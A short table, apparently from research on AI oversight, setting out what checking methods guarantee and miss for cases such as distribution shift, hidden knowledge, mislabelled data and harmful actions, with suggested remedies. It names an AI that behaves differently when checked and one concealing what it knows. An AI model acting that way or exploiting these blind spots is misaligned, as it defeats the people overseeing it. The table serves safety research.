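| Changed conditions | An error of at most ε/*w* on cases like a share *w* of the checked data, and accurate averages if the groups cover the change | Protection against new kinds of cases, or an AI that behaves differently when checked | Audit cases from real use at random |
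| Unreported knowledge | Agreement with human labels | A way to tell what the AI knows from what a person would believe | Examine the AI's internal workings, or meet the stronger standard of universality |
| Wrong labels | Accurate forecasts of reviewers' verdicts | Detection of errors that reviewers share, and a way to combine related evidence | Plant known errors, and break hard judgments into parts people can check |
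| Forecasts that change outcomes | Forecasts that match the outcomes they produce | A reason to expect good outcomes | Withhold forecasts, or forecast the result of each decision |
| Harmful actions | Reliable estimates on the cases tested | Any limit on the AI's goals | Allow an action only if the forecast of harm is low |
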